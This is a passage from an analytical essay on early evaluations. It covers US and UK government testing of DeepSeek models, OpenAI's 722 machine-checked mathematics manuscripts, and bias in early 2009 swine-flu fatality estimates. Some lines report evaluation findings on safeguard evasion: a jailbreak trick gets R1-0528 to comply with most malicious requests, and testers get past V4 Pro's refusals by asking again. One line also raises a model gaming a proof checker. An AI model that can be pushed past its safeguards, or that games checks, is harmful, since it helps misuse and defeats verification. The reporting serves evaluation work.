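The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025 and V4 Pro on 24 April 2026. CAISI, the US government's testing center, took more than eight months to publish an evaluation that covered R1, but only a week to publish one of V4 Pro. Both models were open-weight, so CAISI could download them without asking DeepSeek, whereas AISI had depended on Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. The government's preparation was not the only thing that changed between the two releases, so the difference in speed is an imperfect measure of how much preparing helped.

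### The alarm over R1

R1 raised fears that China was catching up with the United States in AI, and US stock markets fell briefly, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026). People worried that Chinese companies could overtake Western ones at low cost, a concern based on claims about both R1's ability and how cheaply DeepSeek had built it.

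The claim about ability held up fairly well. On several tests, R1 reached scores that OpenAI's o1-preview had first reached 4.3 months earlier. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 sets of tests, found that the gap between open-weight and closed models was smallest around the time of R1's release.

But R1 was much better at answering exam questions than at carrying out tasks. In scores that CAISI published later, R1 got 87.5% on a broad test of knowledge, close to the 89.8% that OpenAI's GPT-5 got. On a set of hacking puzzles, R1 solved only 16.7%, compared with GPT-5's 73.5%. GPT-5 came out about seven months after R1, so these figures don't show how R1 compared with its American rivals in January 2025. They would still have been useful to officials that month, because they suggest that R1 was weak at hacking.

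The claim about cost was harder to check, because even months of testing a model don't reveal what its developer spent on chips, staff and failed attempts. DeepSeek also disclosed that V3, the model on which it built R1, may have acquired knowledge indirectly from web pages containing many answers generated by OpenAI's models, according to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*. If so, DeepSeek's own spending would understate the cost of building such a model from scratch.

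On 30 September 2025, CAISI published its evaluation of R1, an updated version called R1-0528, and the newer V3.1. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model beat V3.1 on almost every test, by the widest margins in software engineering and hacking. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had already risen by nearly 1,000% since January, which means many people had adopted them before CAISI published its warning.

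### Turning test scores into months

CAISI tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a common scoring method. They covered hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two of the nine were not public.

Averaging the scores would be misleading because some benchmarks are much harder than others. CAISI instead used a version of item response theory, which psychologists developed for comparing students who take exams. Each AI model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

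p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. CAISI's record covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks, including older ones.

CAISI then put the abilities on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14 (10^(460/400)), so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

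To convert points into months, CAISI plotted each model's score against its release date and looked for when the best American models had been at V4 Pro's level. The closest match was GPT-5, so CAISI (2026) concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind.

Eight months for 460 points is about 58 points a month. CAISI gave V4 Pro's score a margin of error of 28 points either way, or about two weeks at that rate. But this margin covers only the statistical error in the results CAISI had, and a different choice of benchmarks could change the answer by months.

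### Did CAISI choose the right tests?

DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), had put the gap at about three to six months on standard reasoning tests, where V4 Pro did slightly worse than GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The estimate did not cover hacking, so it could be right about reasoning even if CAISI was right overall.

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, pointed out that three of the nine benchmarks accounted for most of the gap CAISI found. V4 Pro scored 32% on a set of hacking puzzles, 44% on PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) and 46% on ARC-AGI-2's abstract puzzles. GPT-5.5 scored 71% to 79% on all three. On the other six benchmarks, V4 Pro was within seven percentage points of GPT-5.5. CAISI gave its five subject areas equal weight, so the three benchmarks counted for half of the total. CAISI also ran only some of the hacking puzzles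 on V4 Pro and estimated the rest of the score statistically.

CAISI has a fairly good answer to the first point. It had committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. That mattered because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary had welcomed the 2025 evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates". Several of the other six benchmarks were also too easy to separate strong models. On one of the science tests, the small GPT-5.4 mini scored slightly higher than Anthropic's much stronger Claude Opus 4.6. The three hard benchmarks dominate the result partly because they could still show a difference.

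Brand and Lambert also objected to how CAISI ran the tests. It gave every model the same simple tools and a fixed budget, while programmers use models inside specialized software that developers have trained the models to use. This elicitation problem could have made V4 Pro look too weak, but it may also have held back the American models, so its effect on the gap is unclear. Brand and Lambert disagree about the true gap, which Lambert thinks is larger.

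Other estimates vary widely. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis and finds V4 Pro only 2.2 months behind. In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared V4 Pro's hacking with that of older closed models. On separate puzzles, V4 Pro did about as well as a leading model released five months before it. In the simulated attack on a company network, it did worse than a second-tier model seven months older.

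| Estimate | What it compares | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | V4 Pro, general index | 2.2 |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | V4 Pro, reasoning tests | 3–6 |
| Brand and Lambert | Open-weight models since R1, Epoch AI's general index | 3–7 |
| UK AISI | V4 Pro, hacking puzzles | 5 |
| UK AISI | V4 Pro, simulated network attack | More than 7 |
| CAISI | V4 Pro, nine benchmarks | About 8 |
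| *How far behind are open models* | Leading open-weight models, public tests | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Leading open-weight models, private tests | 8–10 |

All of them put V4 Pro, or open-weight models in general, behind the best closed models, so CAISI's finding that V4 Pro lagged is well supported. Its estimate of eight months is much less certain. Researchers disagree even on whether the gap is growing. *How far behind are open models* finds that it has grown since R1, while AISI found that it had narrowed in hacking.

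### The case for secret tests

If the questions in a public benchmark end up in a model's training data, the model may score well only because it remembers the answers. Developers can also train a model on very similar tasks. Outsiders can't easily detect either, so testers keep some benchmarks private.

The last two rows of the table suggest that this makes a large difference. For each benchmark, the analysis set a series of score thresholds and counted the months between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to pass each one. This gap was nearly twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones.

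V4 Pro's software results fit this pattern. It was five points behind Claude Opus 4.6 on a public benchmark of software repairs but 16 points behind on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private. Some of the difference may come from the tasks, since PortBench involves rewriting whole programs rather than fixing faults. V4 Pro also did badly on the hacking puzzles, which are public according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), so secrecy does not explain all of its weak results.

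Private tests have biases of their own. Testers who want to keep their questions from a Chinese developer often run its model on another company's servers, which may slightly worsen its performance and make the gap look larger. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) rejects as naive the explanation that Chinese companies merely train for the tests, though he suspects that they focus on benchmarks slightly more than American companies do. Outsiders also have to take a secret test largely on trust. When CAISI published its result, it had not yet released a detailed description of PortBench.

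### Cheap compared with what?

In 2025 CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less to use than DeepSeek V3.1 for similar performance. In 2026 it found that V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. Across all seven, V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

CAISI's 2026 cost comparison was narrow. It excluded American models that were significantly weaker than V4 Pro or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. This is reasonable for a customer who wants the cheapest American substitute, but it leaves out the expensive models that many customers use. AISI compared V4 Pro with Claude Opus 4.5, which did about as well on AISI's hacking puzzles. On puzzles that both models always solved, V4 Pro cost $0.28 per puzzle and Opus cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. V4 Pro was only slightly cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, so the size of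 its price advantage depends on which American model it is compared with.

### What open weights change

CAISI downloaded V4 Pro and ran it on servers it controlled, so DeepSeek could not see the questions, change the model during testing or refuse access. Other testers with powerful enough hardware for its 1.6 trillion parameters could examine exactly the same model, much as laboratories could study Omicron's genome once it was in a shared database. To check that its copy worked properly, CAISI first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores.

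Testing was more limited when the weights were not yet available. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights later that month. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the leading American models in one kind of coding test. Within a week, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind those models at hacking, but explained that the agencies could run only selected tests because of the way the model was hosted.

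Open weights are less help in finding out who uses a model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported in November that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track. Officials also had trouble finding out who was using Log4j.

Officials also have fewer options if tests of an open-weight model reveal a danger. Anthropic could limit Mythos Preview to a few dozen organizations, but nobody can recall an open-weight model, and users can remove its safeguards. V4 Pro sometimes refused AISI's hacking tasks, and the testers got around this by asking again. Officials can warn defenders after a quick assessment of such a model, but it is too late to stop the release.

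### Why the second evaluation was so much faster

Open weights can't explain why the government assessed V4 Pro faster than R1, because both models had them. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI also ran its own copies of DeepSeek's models in 2025.

By April 2026, CAISI had a set of benchmarks, results for dozens of other models and a statistical method for combining them. It only had to run the new model and add the results. This preparation must have saved a good deal of time.

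But CAISI can't have spent most of the eight months in 2025 on testing, because its evaluation included GPT-5, which came out only in August. CAISI received its mandate to examine foreign AI in June, and President Trump's AI Action Plan then instructed it to publish evaluations of Chinese models. Counting from the June mandate, the work took less than four months.

V4 Pro was also widely expected. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) describes a failed training run and a move to Chinese chips that delayed the model by months, so CAISI had plenty of time to prepare.

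The second evaluation was also much narrower. It was a web page about capabilities and cost, whereas the first ran to 69 pages, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek*, and covered censorship and attacks that hijack a model. CAISI's other evaluations of Chinese models suggest that scope affected the timing.

| Model | Released | Evaluation published | Days | Scope |
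|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (with two later versions) | 20 January 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 253 | Capabilities, cost, security, censorship |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 | Capabilities, censorship |
| V4 Pro | 24 April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | 7 | Capabilities, cost |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | Dated 8 July 2026 | At least 22 | Capabilities, security, safeguards |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 7 | Hacking only |

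Kimi K2 Thinking is a fairer comparison with V4 Pro than R1 is, because CAISI already had its mandate and many of its tests by then. The delay fell from 36 days for Kimi K2 Thinking to seven for V4 Pro. It rose again with GLM-5.2, for which CAISI also tested safeguards and resistance to hijacking. The GLM-5.2 report cites a share value from 17 July, so it probably came out even later than its stated date.

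V4 Pro was easy to rank because it was weaker than models CAISI had already tested. It failed more than half the tasks on the three hardest benchmarks, so they were hard enough to measure its ability. AISI's hacking puzzles had been too easy to do the same for Mythos Preview. If V4 Pro had been far ahead of every earlier model, CAISI would have had the same problem, however quickly it ran the tests.

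## OpenAI's mathematics papers of October 2026: a jump that could be checked by machine

The model behind OpenAI's mathematics papers could do things that no earlier model had done, unlike DeepSeek's V4 Pro. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by this unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 open problems. Experts had failed for decades to solve some of the problems, and one manuscript was 199 pages long.

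A referee can spend months on one difficult paper, so assessing the release by ordinary methods would have taken years. But about 45% of the papers came with code that let a computer check at least part of the mathematics. Within a day, experts were fairly sure that one of the most famous results was correct, although hardly anyone understood the proof.

### Signs in September

The release was less sudden than it looked. According to OpenAI's statement of 21 September, *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the company had started training the model on 28 August. When the statement came out, the model had already solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a $1 million prize question about the equations of fluid flow, and more than 100 other long-standing problems. The pace surprised OpenAI's mathematicians.

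Rumors had also reached Dor Minzer of MIT, a leading expert on the unique games conjecture. Friends told him on 11 September that OpenAI might have proved it, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026). Three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone result of their own.

OpenAI consulted an independent group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study, including Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten, on how to release the results. The developer and a few outsiders therefore had a head start of several weeks on everyone else, as with Claude Mythos Preview.

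### How a computer checks a proof

Mathematicians usually write proofs in ordinary language and leave out steps they expect readers to fill in. In a formal proof, the author writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the argument in a programming language with exact rules. Lean is the most popular such language among mathematicians (Taylor, 2026, *Lean for the working mathematician*). It has a large library of mathematics that it has already checked, called Mathlib, so authors don't have to prove everything from scratch.

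Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows from the basic axioms or from something already proved. Nobody has to understand the argument, and its length hardly matters. But Lean cannot check whether the theorem in the code is the one the author intended.

Suppose someone tries to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but mistakenly defines "prime" to include every odd number. The theorem is then trivial, because any even number is 1 plus an odd number, and Lean will accept the proof. An expert therefore has to read the formal statement and its definitions, and check that the code adds no extra assumptions. This is usually far less work than reading the proof.

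For the 199-page paper, the remaining task is small. The paper concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, and it proves that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) point out in *On mass-produced math* that the formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function, which leaves little room for a mistake. By 10 October, four days after the release, someone had independently repeated the computer check.

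Most of the other formal statements got less attention. Leech and colleagues wrote the same day that 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. More than a month after the release, nobody had systematically run the tests that AI-written Lean code needs for many of the results, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean.

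The tests matter because about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, roughly one in eight, came with code that did not state the paper's main result, as theHigherGeometer (2026) noted on Mastodon, quoting Xena. One paper, for example, is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which is impressive but is not the conjecture. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main result.

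Lean itself had recently contained a bug that could make it accept a false proof, and an AI trained to get proofs accepted might find another. Xena still considered Lean code an important sign that a result was correct, provided somebody had run the tests.

### The unique games conjecture

In a unique game, a player gives each variable a value from a fixed list. Each rule links two variables, and the value of one determines the value of the other. If some solution obeys all the rules, it is easy to find, because the player can try each value for one variable, and each choice settles every variable connected to it.

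The conjecture is about games in which the best solution breaks a few rules. For any small numbers ε and δ, and a long enough list of values, it is NP-hard to distinguish between

- games in which some solution obeys at least a share 1 − ε of the rules, and
- games in which no solution obeys more than a share δ.

If both numbers are 0.01, the best solution obeys at least 99% of the rules in the first kind of game and at most 1% in the second. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in a huge family for which nobody knows a fast general method. If the conjecture is true, doing even slightly better than the standard approximation methods is also NP-hard for many optimization problems.

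Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist who had worked on the conjecture for years, started reading OpenAI's proof on the night of the release. Her husband published some of her messages the next day in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). She found the paper so badly written that she could not read it without help from AI. When she asked OpenAI's Astra model what the central construction was meant to achieve, it had to combine claims from all over the paper to answer. But she had already spotted the main novelty, which she called a "completely new bizarre code with a noise test".

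Aaronson wrote that they were "pretty sure" it was a proof, and pointed to the Lean certificate. He also thought that humans had so far understood essentially none of the proofs in the release. The experts knew the conclusion first and had to work back to the reasoning behind it, whereas engineers understood Heartbleed's mechanism at once and spent days working out its consequences.

*What the Machine Invented* (2026), which appeared later in October, gives a clearer account. It reports that the formal proof fills 475 Lean files and covers the full conjecture. The files also prove several older theorems that the proof relies on, so readers don't have to take those on trust.

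Like many hardness proofs, it translates a problem that is known to be hard into the new one. If the original problem has a solution, the resulting game must have a solution that obeys nearly all the rules. If it has none, every attempt at the game must break nearly all of them. The model's new device is a function C, which turns a long string of bits x into a short label, together with a recipe for random noise a. The noise rarely changes the label:

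Pr[C(x + a) ≠ C(x)] ≤ p*,

where p* is a small number chosen in advance. A player who answers honestly therefore loses very little. But any sufficiently rich set of linear checks on the string detects the noise at least one time in eight, which largely rules out complicated ways of cheating. A theorem by Khot, Minzer and Safra, which existed before the AI proof, can then deal with the simpler ones.

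Even with this explanation, the proof was hard to follow. On 21 October Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, wrote in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) that he was still hoping for simplified versions. He had found that Anthropic's Claude wrote up OpenAI's results better than OpenAI's model had. He also admitted that he had given up on fully understanding some famous proofs by humans, and had trusted their authors and other readers instead. Accepting a theorem without understanding its proof is therefore nothing new, and a Lean check is arguably a better reason to do so than the hope that a colleague read the proof carefully.

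### One wrong sign

OpenAI warned at the release that results without a formal proof might contain errors (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*). Less than 24 hours later, it withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had Lean code. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on.

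OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts within days. The changes ranged from repairing proofs to correcting an outdated citation, according to 金融界 (2026), a Chinese financial news site. Leech and colleagues consider this many repairs normal in new mathematics.

Roughly 400 of the papers had no code, so the three withdrawals are less than 1% of them. But those were only the fatal errors found within a day, and the true rate could be much higher. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, an AI system that referees papers, found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, all of which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions still held after revision. If the papers without code are similar, most contain mistakes, but most of their main results are true.

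Relying on ordinary AI reviews to find the exceptions would be risky. In another case from the same paper, a mathematician used AI to repair a broken proof, and three further reviews by ChatGPT and OpenAI's Codex found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof.

An error in one paper can also invalidate others that rely on it. The release includes a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. That proof depends on two other new results from the release, and nobody had confirmed either by 10 October.

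Much of the checking depended on outside mathematicians who had not asked for the work, and some objected. 金融界 reported that on 7 October an association that wants to protect mathematics from AI urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, and that Fields Medal winner Terence Tao reposted its statement.

### 372 results from about 4,000 problems

A correct proof of a famous conjecture shows that the model can do at least that much, but it is weak evidence about abilities that no program can check. By 16 October, Avigad, Buzzard and other specialists in formal proof had written in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that AI had become "remarkably good at proving theorems". Their concern was that people would now rush to formalize everything and do it badly.

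Leech and colleagues found that only 78 of the 372 results, or 21%, were counterexamples. This suggests that the model was not mainly good at searching for single cases that refute a general claim.

Checking the model's proofs does not show how often it succeeds. The same published proofs could come from a model that solved 372 of 400 problems or 372 of 40,000. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed giving the model about 4,000 problems, so the 372 with published results are about 9% of the total. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 234 problems or 6% of all those the model tried, and another 27% as solved in special cases.

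An earlier OpenAI announcement had given a success rate of 45%. A harder set of problems could account for the whole drop in October, so the model had not necessarily become worse. Neither figure predicts how the model would do on problems that somebody else chose, because the success rate depends on how hard the problems are.

The results were also cheap. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI's 6 October announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, puts the average computation per result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. Leech and colleagues convert this, very roughly, to between $100 and $1,000. If the failed attempts cost about as much, OpenAI could have run all 4,000 for between $400,000 and $4 million.

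But OpenAI disclosed that the zeta function result did not come from its standard procedure, so it probably took far more computation than the average. The model might also have solved some of the remaining problems with more computation, which led to more successes in AISI's simulated attacks, so the 9% is another lower bound.

OpenAI published its prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the proofs. A prompt can contain a lot of help, such as a suggestion of which method to try, and outsiders could not see how much help the model had received with the rest. Mathematicians had hundreds of OpenAI's proofs to examine but could not use the model that wrote them. With access, they could have learned a good deal by giving it new problems and counting how many it solved, as government testers could with V4 Pro and Mythos Preview.

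## Why first-week estimates err, and in which direction

Nobody could tell how often OpenAI's mathematics model succeeded until the company disclosed how many problems it had tried. Epidemiologists have a similar difficulty early in an outbreak, because they can count deaths fairly soon but don't know how many people have caught the disease. In the 2009 influenza pandemic, the first figures from Mexico suggested that the new virus killed more than one patient in four, but it actually killed about one in 5,000 of the people it infected.

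Early errors have several causes, and some make a threat look milder than it is, so first estimates are not always too high.

### From 27% to 0.02%

On 24 April 2009, WHO's *Influenza-like illness in the United States and Mexico* reported more than 854 cases of pneumonia in Mexico City, with 59 deaths. It also reported seven confirmed cases in the United States, all mild, of a new H1N1 influenza virus soon known as swine flu. A reader that day could have put the death rate at 7% from the Mexican figures or at zero from the US ones.

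Five days later, WHO's *Description of the situation* (2009) listed 26 confirmed cases in Mexico, seven of them fatal. The next day WHO listed 97 confirmed cases and still seven deaths. By 5 May there were 949 cases and 42 deaths, according to CDC, the US public health agency.

The ratio fell because Mexico was finding more of the milder cases. According to a summary in the medical journal NEJM, Mexico at first counted people as suspected cases only if they had severe respiratory illness with difficulty breathing. By 5 May, a fever with a cough or sore throat was enough.

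On 11 May, researchers at Imperial College London, working with WHO and Mexican agencies, put swine flu's death rate at about 4 in 1,000, according to Infection Control Today's *Swine Flu* (2009). They compared the virus to the one behind the 1957 pandemic. Other countries were carefully testing travelers returning from Mexico, so the researchers used the number infected to estimate roughly how common the virus was there. They estimated about 23,000 infections in Mexico by late April, when Mexican laboratories had confirmed only 97.

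| Basis of the estimate | Deaths | Cases or infections | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia cases in Mexico City, 24 April | 59 | 854 | 6.9% |
| Confirmed cases in Mexico, 29 April | 7 | 26 | 27% |
| Confirmed cases in Mexico, 30 April | 7 | 97 | 7.2% |
| Confirmed cases in Mexico, 5 May | 42 | 949 | 4.4% |
| Imperial's estimate for Mexico, late April | 101 | 23,000 | 0.4% |
| The same, with a corrected number of deaths | 21 | 23,000 | 0.09% |
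| United States, whole first year | 12,469 | 60.8 million | 0.02% |

Imperial's range of 0.3% to 1.8% allowed for different assumptions about the travelers. But 92 of the 101 deaths were only suspected to be from the new virus, and most of those turned out not to be. The corrected figure of 21 deaths lowered the ratio to 0.09%, with a range of about 0.07% to 0.35%.

The American figures in the last row come from *Estimating the burden of 2009 pandemic influenza A (H1N1)* (2011). *Estimating age-specific cumulative incidence for the 2009 influenza pandemic* (Van Kerkhove, Hirve and colleagues, 2013) reached the same ratio of 0.02% for the world. It combined blood-antibody surveys from 19 countries and estimated that the virus infected 24% of the population in its first year.

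The final global ratio is below both of Imperial's ranges, but the researchers may have been less wrong about Mexico than this suggests, because the true ratio there could well have been higher. Death rates varied almost twentyfold between some countries in the Americas and Europe, according to *Global mortality estimates for the 2009 influenza pandemic from the GLaMOR project* (2013).

### Two errors that can cancel

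An early fatality ratio is simply the number of deaths reported so far divided by the number of cases reported so far. In a growing outbreak it is roughly

early ratio = c × v × d / i.

Here c is the true chance that an infected person dies. Some of the people infected so far will eventually die, and v is the share of those deaths that have already happened. The authorities count a share d of deaths and a share i of infections.

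Suppose cases double every 3 days and people who die do so 14 days after their infection is counted. People dying today were counted two weeks ago, when the outbreak was about 1/25 of its current size, because 2^(14/3) is about 25. So only about 4% of the deaths that will eventually occur among people counted so far have happened. If the true fatality ratio is 1%, 10,000 infections will eventually cause 100 deaths, but only four people have died so far. The early estimate is therefore 0.04%, which is 25 times too low.

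Now suppose that the authorities still count every death but only one infection in 25. They see 400 cases and four deaths, which happens to give the correct ratio of 1%. When the outbreak stops growing, the remaining deaths occur and the ratio rises toward 25%, even though the virus hasn't changed. Garske, Legrand and colleagues (2009) note in *Assessing the severity of the novel influenza A/H1N1 pandemic* that the ratio also rose during the SARS epidemic, raising fears that the virus was mutating into something deadlier.

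The 25-fold error depends on every death occurring after exactly 14 days. In *Potential Biases in Estimating Absolute and Relative Case-Fatality Risks during Outbreaks*, Lipsitch, Donnelly and colleagues (2015) also assume a fixed delay, but for a slower epidemic, with a three-week delay and a two-week doubling time. They calculate an error factor of 2^(3/2), or about 2.8, and warn that it is approximate because real delays vary.

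Britton and Scalia Tomba (2019), in *Estimation in emerging epidemics*, give the general formula:

v = ∫ e^(−rs) h(s) ds,

where r is the growth rate and h(s) describes how the delays s are distributed. With a doubling time of 3 days, r is 0.231. If the delays follow an exponential distribution with a mean μ of 14 days, the formula reduces to v = 1/(1 + rμ), and the early ratio is only about four times too low. Many people then die within a few days, and because recent infections are so numerous, these quick deaths make up much of the total. Any variation in the delay makes the error smaller, so a fixed delay is the worst case for a given average.

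In Mexico, the delay between symptoms and death distorted the fatality ratio much less than the uncounted infections did. Imperial's estimates imply that infections were doubling about every six days, and Garske and colleagues note that people in the 1918 pandemic died nine days after their first symptoms on average. If every death in Mexico had taken nine days, the delay alone would have made the ratio nearly three times too low. But laboratories had confirmed only about one infection in 240 and about one death in three, which together made the ratio about 80 times too high. Correcting the 7% of 30 April only for the delay would have raised it to about 20%, even further from the truth.

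Garske and colleagues warned in July 2009 that Mexico's high fatality ratio probably reflected a focus on the most severe cases rather than a more dangerous form of the virus. They suspected that the same bias was starting to appear in the United States, where there were too many cases to test them all. They thought the true ratio might be similar to that of ordinary seasonal flu, which was a good forecast. They also pointed out that a mild virus can still kill more people than seasonal flu if few people are immune to it, because it infects many more.

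In some other outbreaks, early fatality ratios were too low. Few SARS infections were mild enough to escape notice, so missed cases distorted the ratio less than the delay before patients died or recovered. *Estimates of the severity of coronavirus disease 2019* describes the same problem in early 2020, when the outcome of a COVID-19 case might not be known for two or three weeks.

Fatality rates can also differ because researchers count different people as cases. A New Zealand blood survey described in *Risk Factors and Immunity in a Nationally Representative Population* suggested that about 782,000 people had caught the 2009 virus, nearly half of them without noticing symptoms. The country's 35 known deaths were 0.008% of people with symptoms but 0.004% of everyone infected. Both figures are correct, but someone comparing them could mistake the difference in definition for a difference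 in severity.

### Does an outbreak look faster or slower than it is?

People mostly hear about outbreaks that grow, and this alone can make a disease seem to spread faster than it does. If each infected person infects 1.5 others on average, and the number varies at random (following a Poisson distribution), about 42% of outbreaks that begin with one person will die out by chance. In the others, the first person infects 2.1 people on average, so an analyst who studied only the beginnings of these outbreaks would overestimate transmission by about 40%. The effect fades as cases accumulate and chance variation averages out. Kristian Andersen suspected something similar with Omicron, but he was wrong.

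Missing the earliest infections has a similar effect. If ten people fall ill and officials know of only two who could have infected them, each of the two seems to have infected five. Brizzi, O'Driscoll and Dorigatti (2022), in *Refining Reproduction Number Estimates to Account for Unobserved Generations of Infection*, note that several standard methods overestimate transmission early in an epidemic. They correct for this by extending the growth curve backward to fill in the unobserved infections.

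An increase in testing can also look like an increase in disease. Mexico's confirmed cases rose from 97 to 949 in five days, doubling about every day and a half, but the virus was spreading only about a quarter as fast. Most of the rise must have come from laboratories working through samples and from the wider search for cases.

Late reports make growth look slower. If cases double every three days but laboratories have so far reported only half of today's, today's figure will be the same as the one from three days ago, and the epidemic will seem to have stopped growing.

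Contact tracing has a less obvious bias in the same direction. Investigators usually start with a patient and look for whoever infected them. In a growing epidemic, most infectious people caught the disease recently, so investigators find too many short gaps between one infection and the next. If the gaps seem shorter than they are, each person needs to infect fewer others to explain the observed growth. In an example based on the West African Ebola epidemic, Britton and Scalia Tomba found that this bias made the estimate of how many people each patient infects 8% too low. Combined with two other errors in tracing data, it could make the estimate 23% too low.

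These errors are small compared with the ones that affect fatality estimates. SAGE's first estimate of Omicron's doubling time was about twice the true value, but it was still close enough to show that the situation was urgent.

The first patients may also differ from later ones. Mexico's first patients were unusually ill because the country was looking for pneumonia, while many of South Africa's first Omicron patients were students, who tend to have mild illness. This bias can push estimates of severity either way, so officials have to ask how each group of patients came to their attention.

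### One worst case on top of another

When planners don't know a number, they often choose a pessimistic estimate to be safe. This is sensible for a single number, but a forecast may multiply several such estimates together.

In 2009 the British government planned for 30% of the population to fall ill and for 0.1% to 0.35% of those people to die, according to *The novel influenza A (H1N1) virus pandemic*. In a population of about 62 million, that would have meant about 19,000 to 65,000 deaths. The higher figure matches the worst case in The Independent's *Swine flu outbreak cost UK £1.2bn*. The official review, *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (Hine, 2010), put the number of known deaths at 457. Some deaths must have gone unrecorded, but probably not nearly enough to reach even the lower estimate.

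Britain's general plan for a flu pandemic assumed a worse outcome still. In a planning document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), up to half the population falls ill and up to 2.5% of those people die, for a total of about 750,000 deaths. The planners recommended this total even though they acknowledged that combining the two figures "can be misleading" and that both were relatively unlikely to be so high at once.

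Multiplying several cautious estimates produces a forecast that is more cautious than any one of them. Suppose a forecast multiplies two independent, equally uncertain unknowns that follow lognormal distributions, as is common for such quantities. If a planner sets each at a level it has only a 5% chance of exceeding, the result has about a 1% chance of being too low. With four such unknowns, the chance is about 1 in 2,000, though the planner may still think of the result as a 1-in-20 case. These chances are higher if the unknowns tend to be high together, as when crowded hospitals raise the death rate.

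Assumptions about behavior can also make estimates too pessimistic, even when nobody intends that. The British scenarios for Omicron, for example, left out the precautions people would take on their own.

Hine noticed a tendency in emergencies to assume the worst case and pay for a response to match. The alternative she described was to plan for the most likely outcome, watch events closely and change course if necessary. She wanted ministers to choose deliberately between the two. That seems right, though the best choice depends on how quickly a government can change course. If vaccine takes months to order, the government may have to prepare for something worse than it expects, but it should still be able to tell the public what it expects.

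### Reasons to reassure and reasons to warn

Some early statements are wrong because of what the speaker stands to lose, as when TEPCO avoided the word "meltdown". An agency responsible for protecting people has the opposite incentive, since the public is more likely to forgive a false alarm than a disaster it wasn't warned about. Companies that sell security tools also gain from a frightening estimate.

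The effect of such motives is hard to measure because honest mistakes can look the same from outside. The NRC seems to have been honestly mistaken about the fuel pool at Unit 4. Anthropic had an interest in making Claude Mythos Preview look powerful, yet much of what it claimed held up. A source's motive is a good reason to look for independent evidence. Adjusting an estimate up or down because of a motive is hard to justify, since there is no way to tell from the motive how large the adjustment should be.

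### Are first estimates usually too high?

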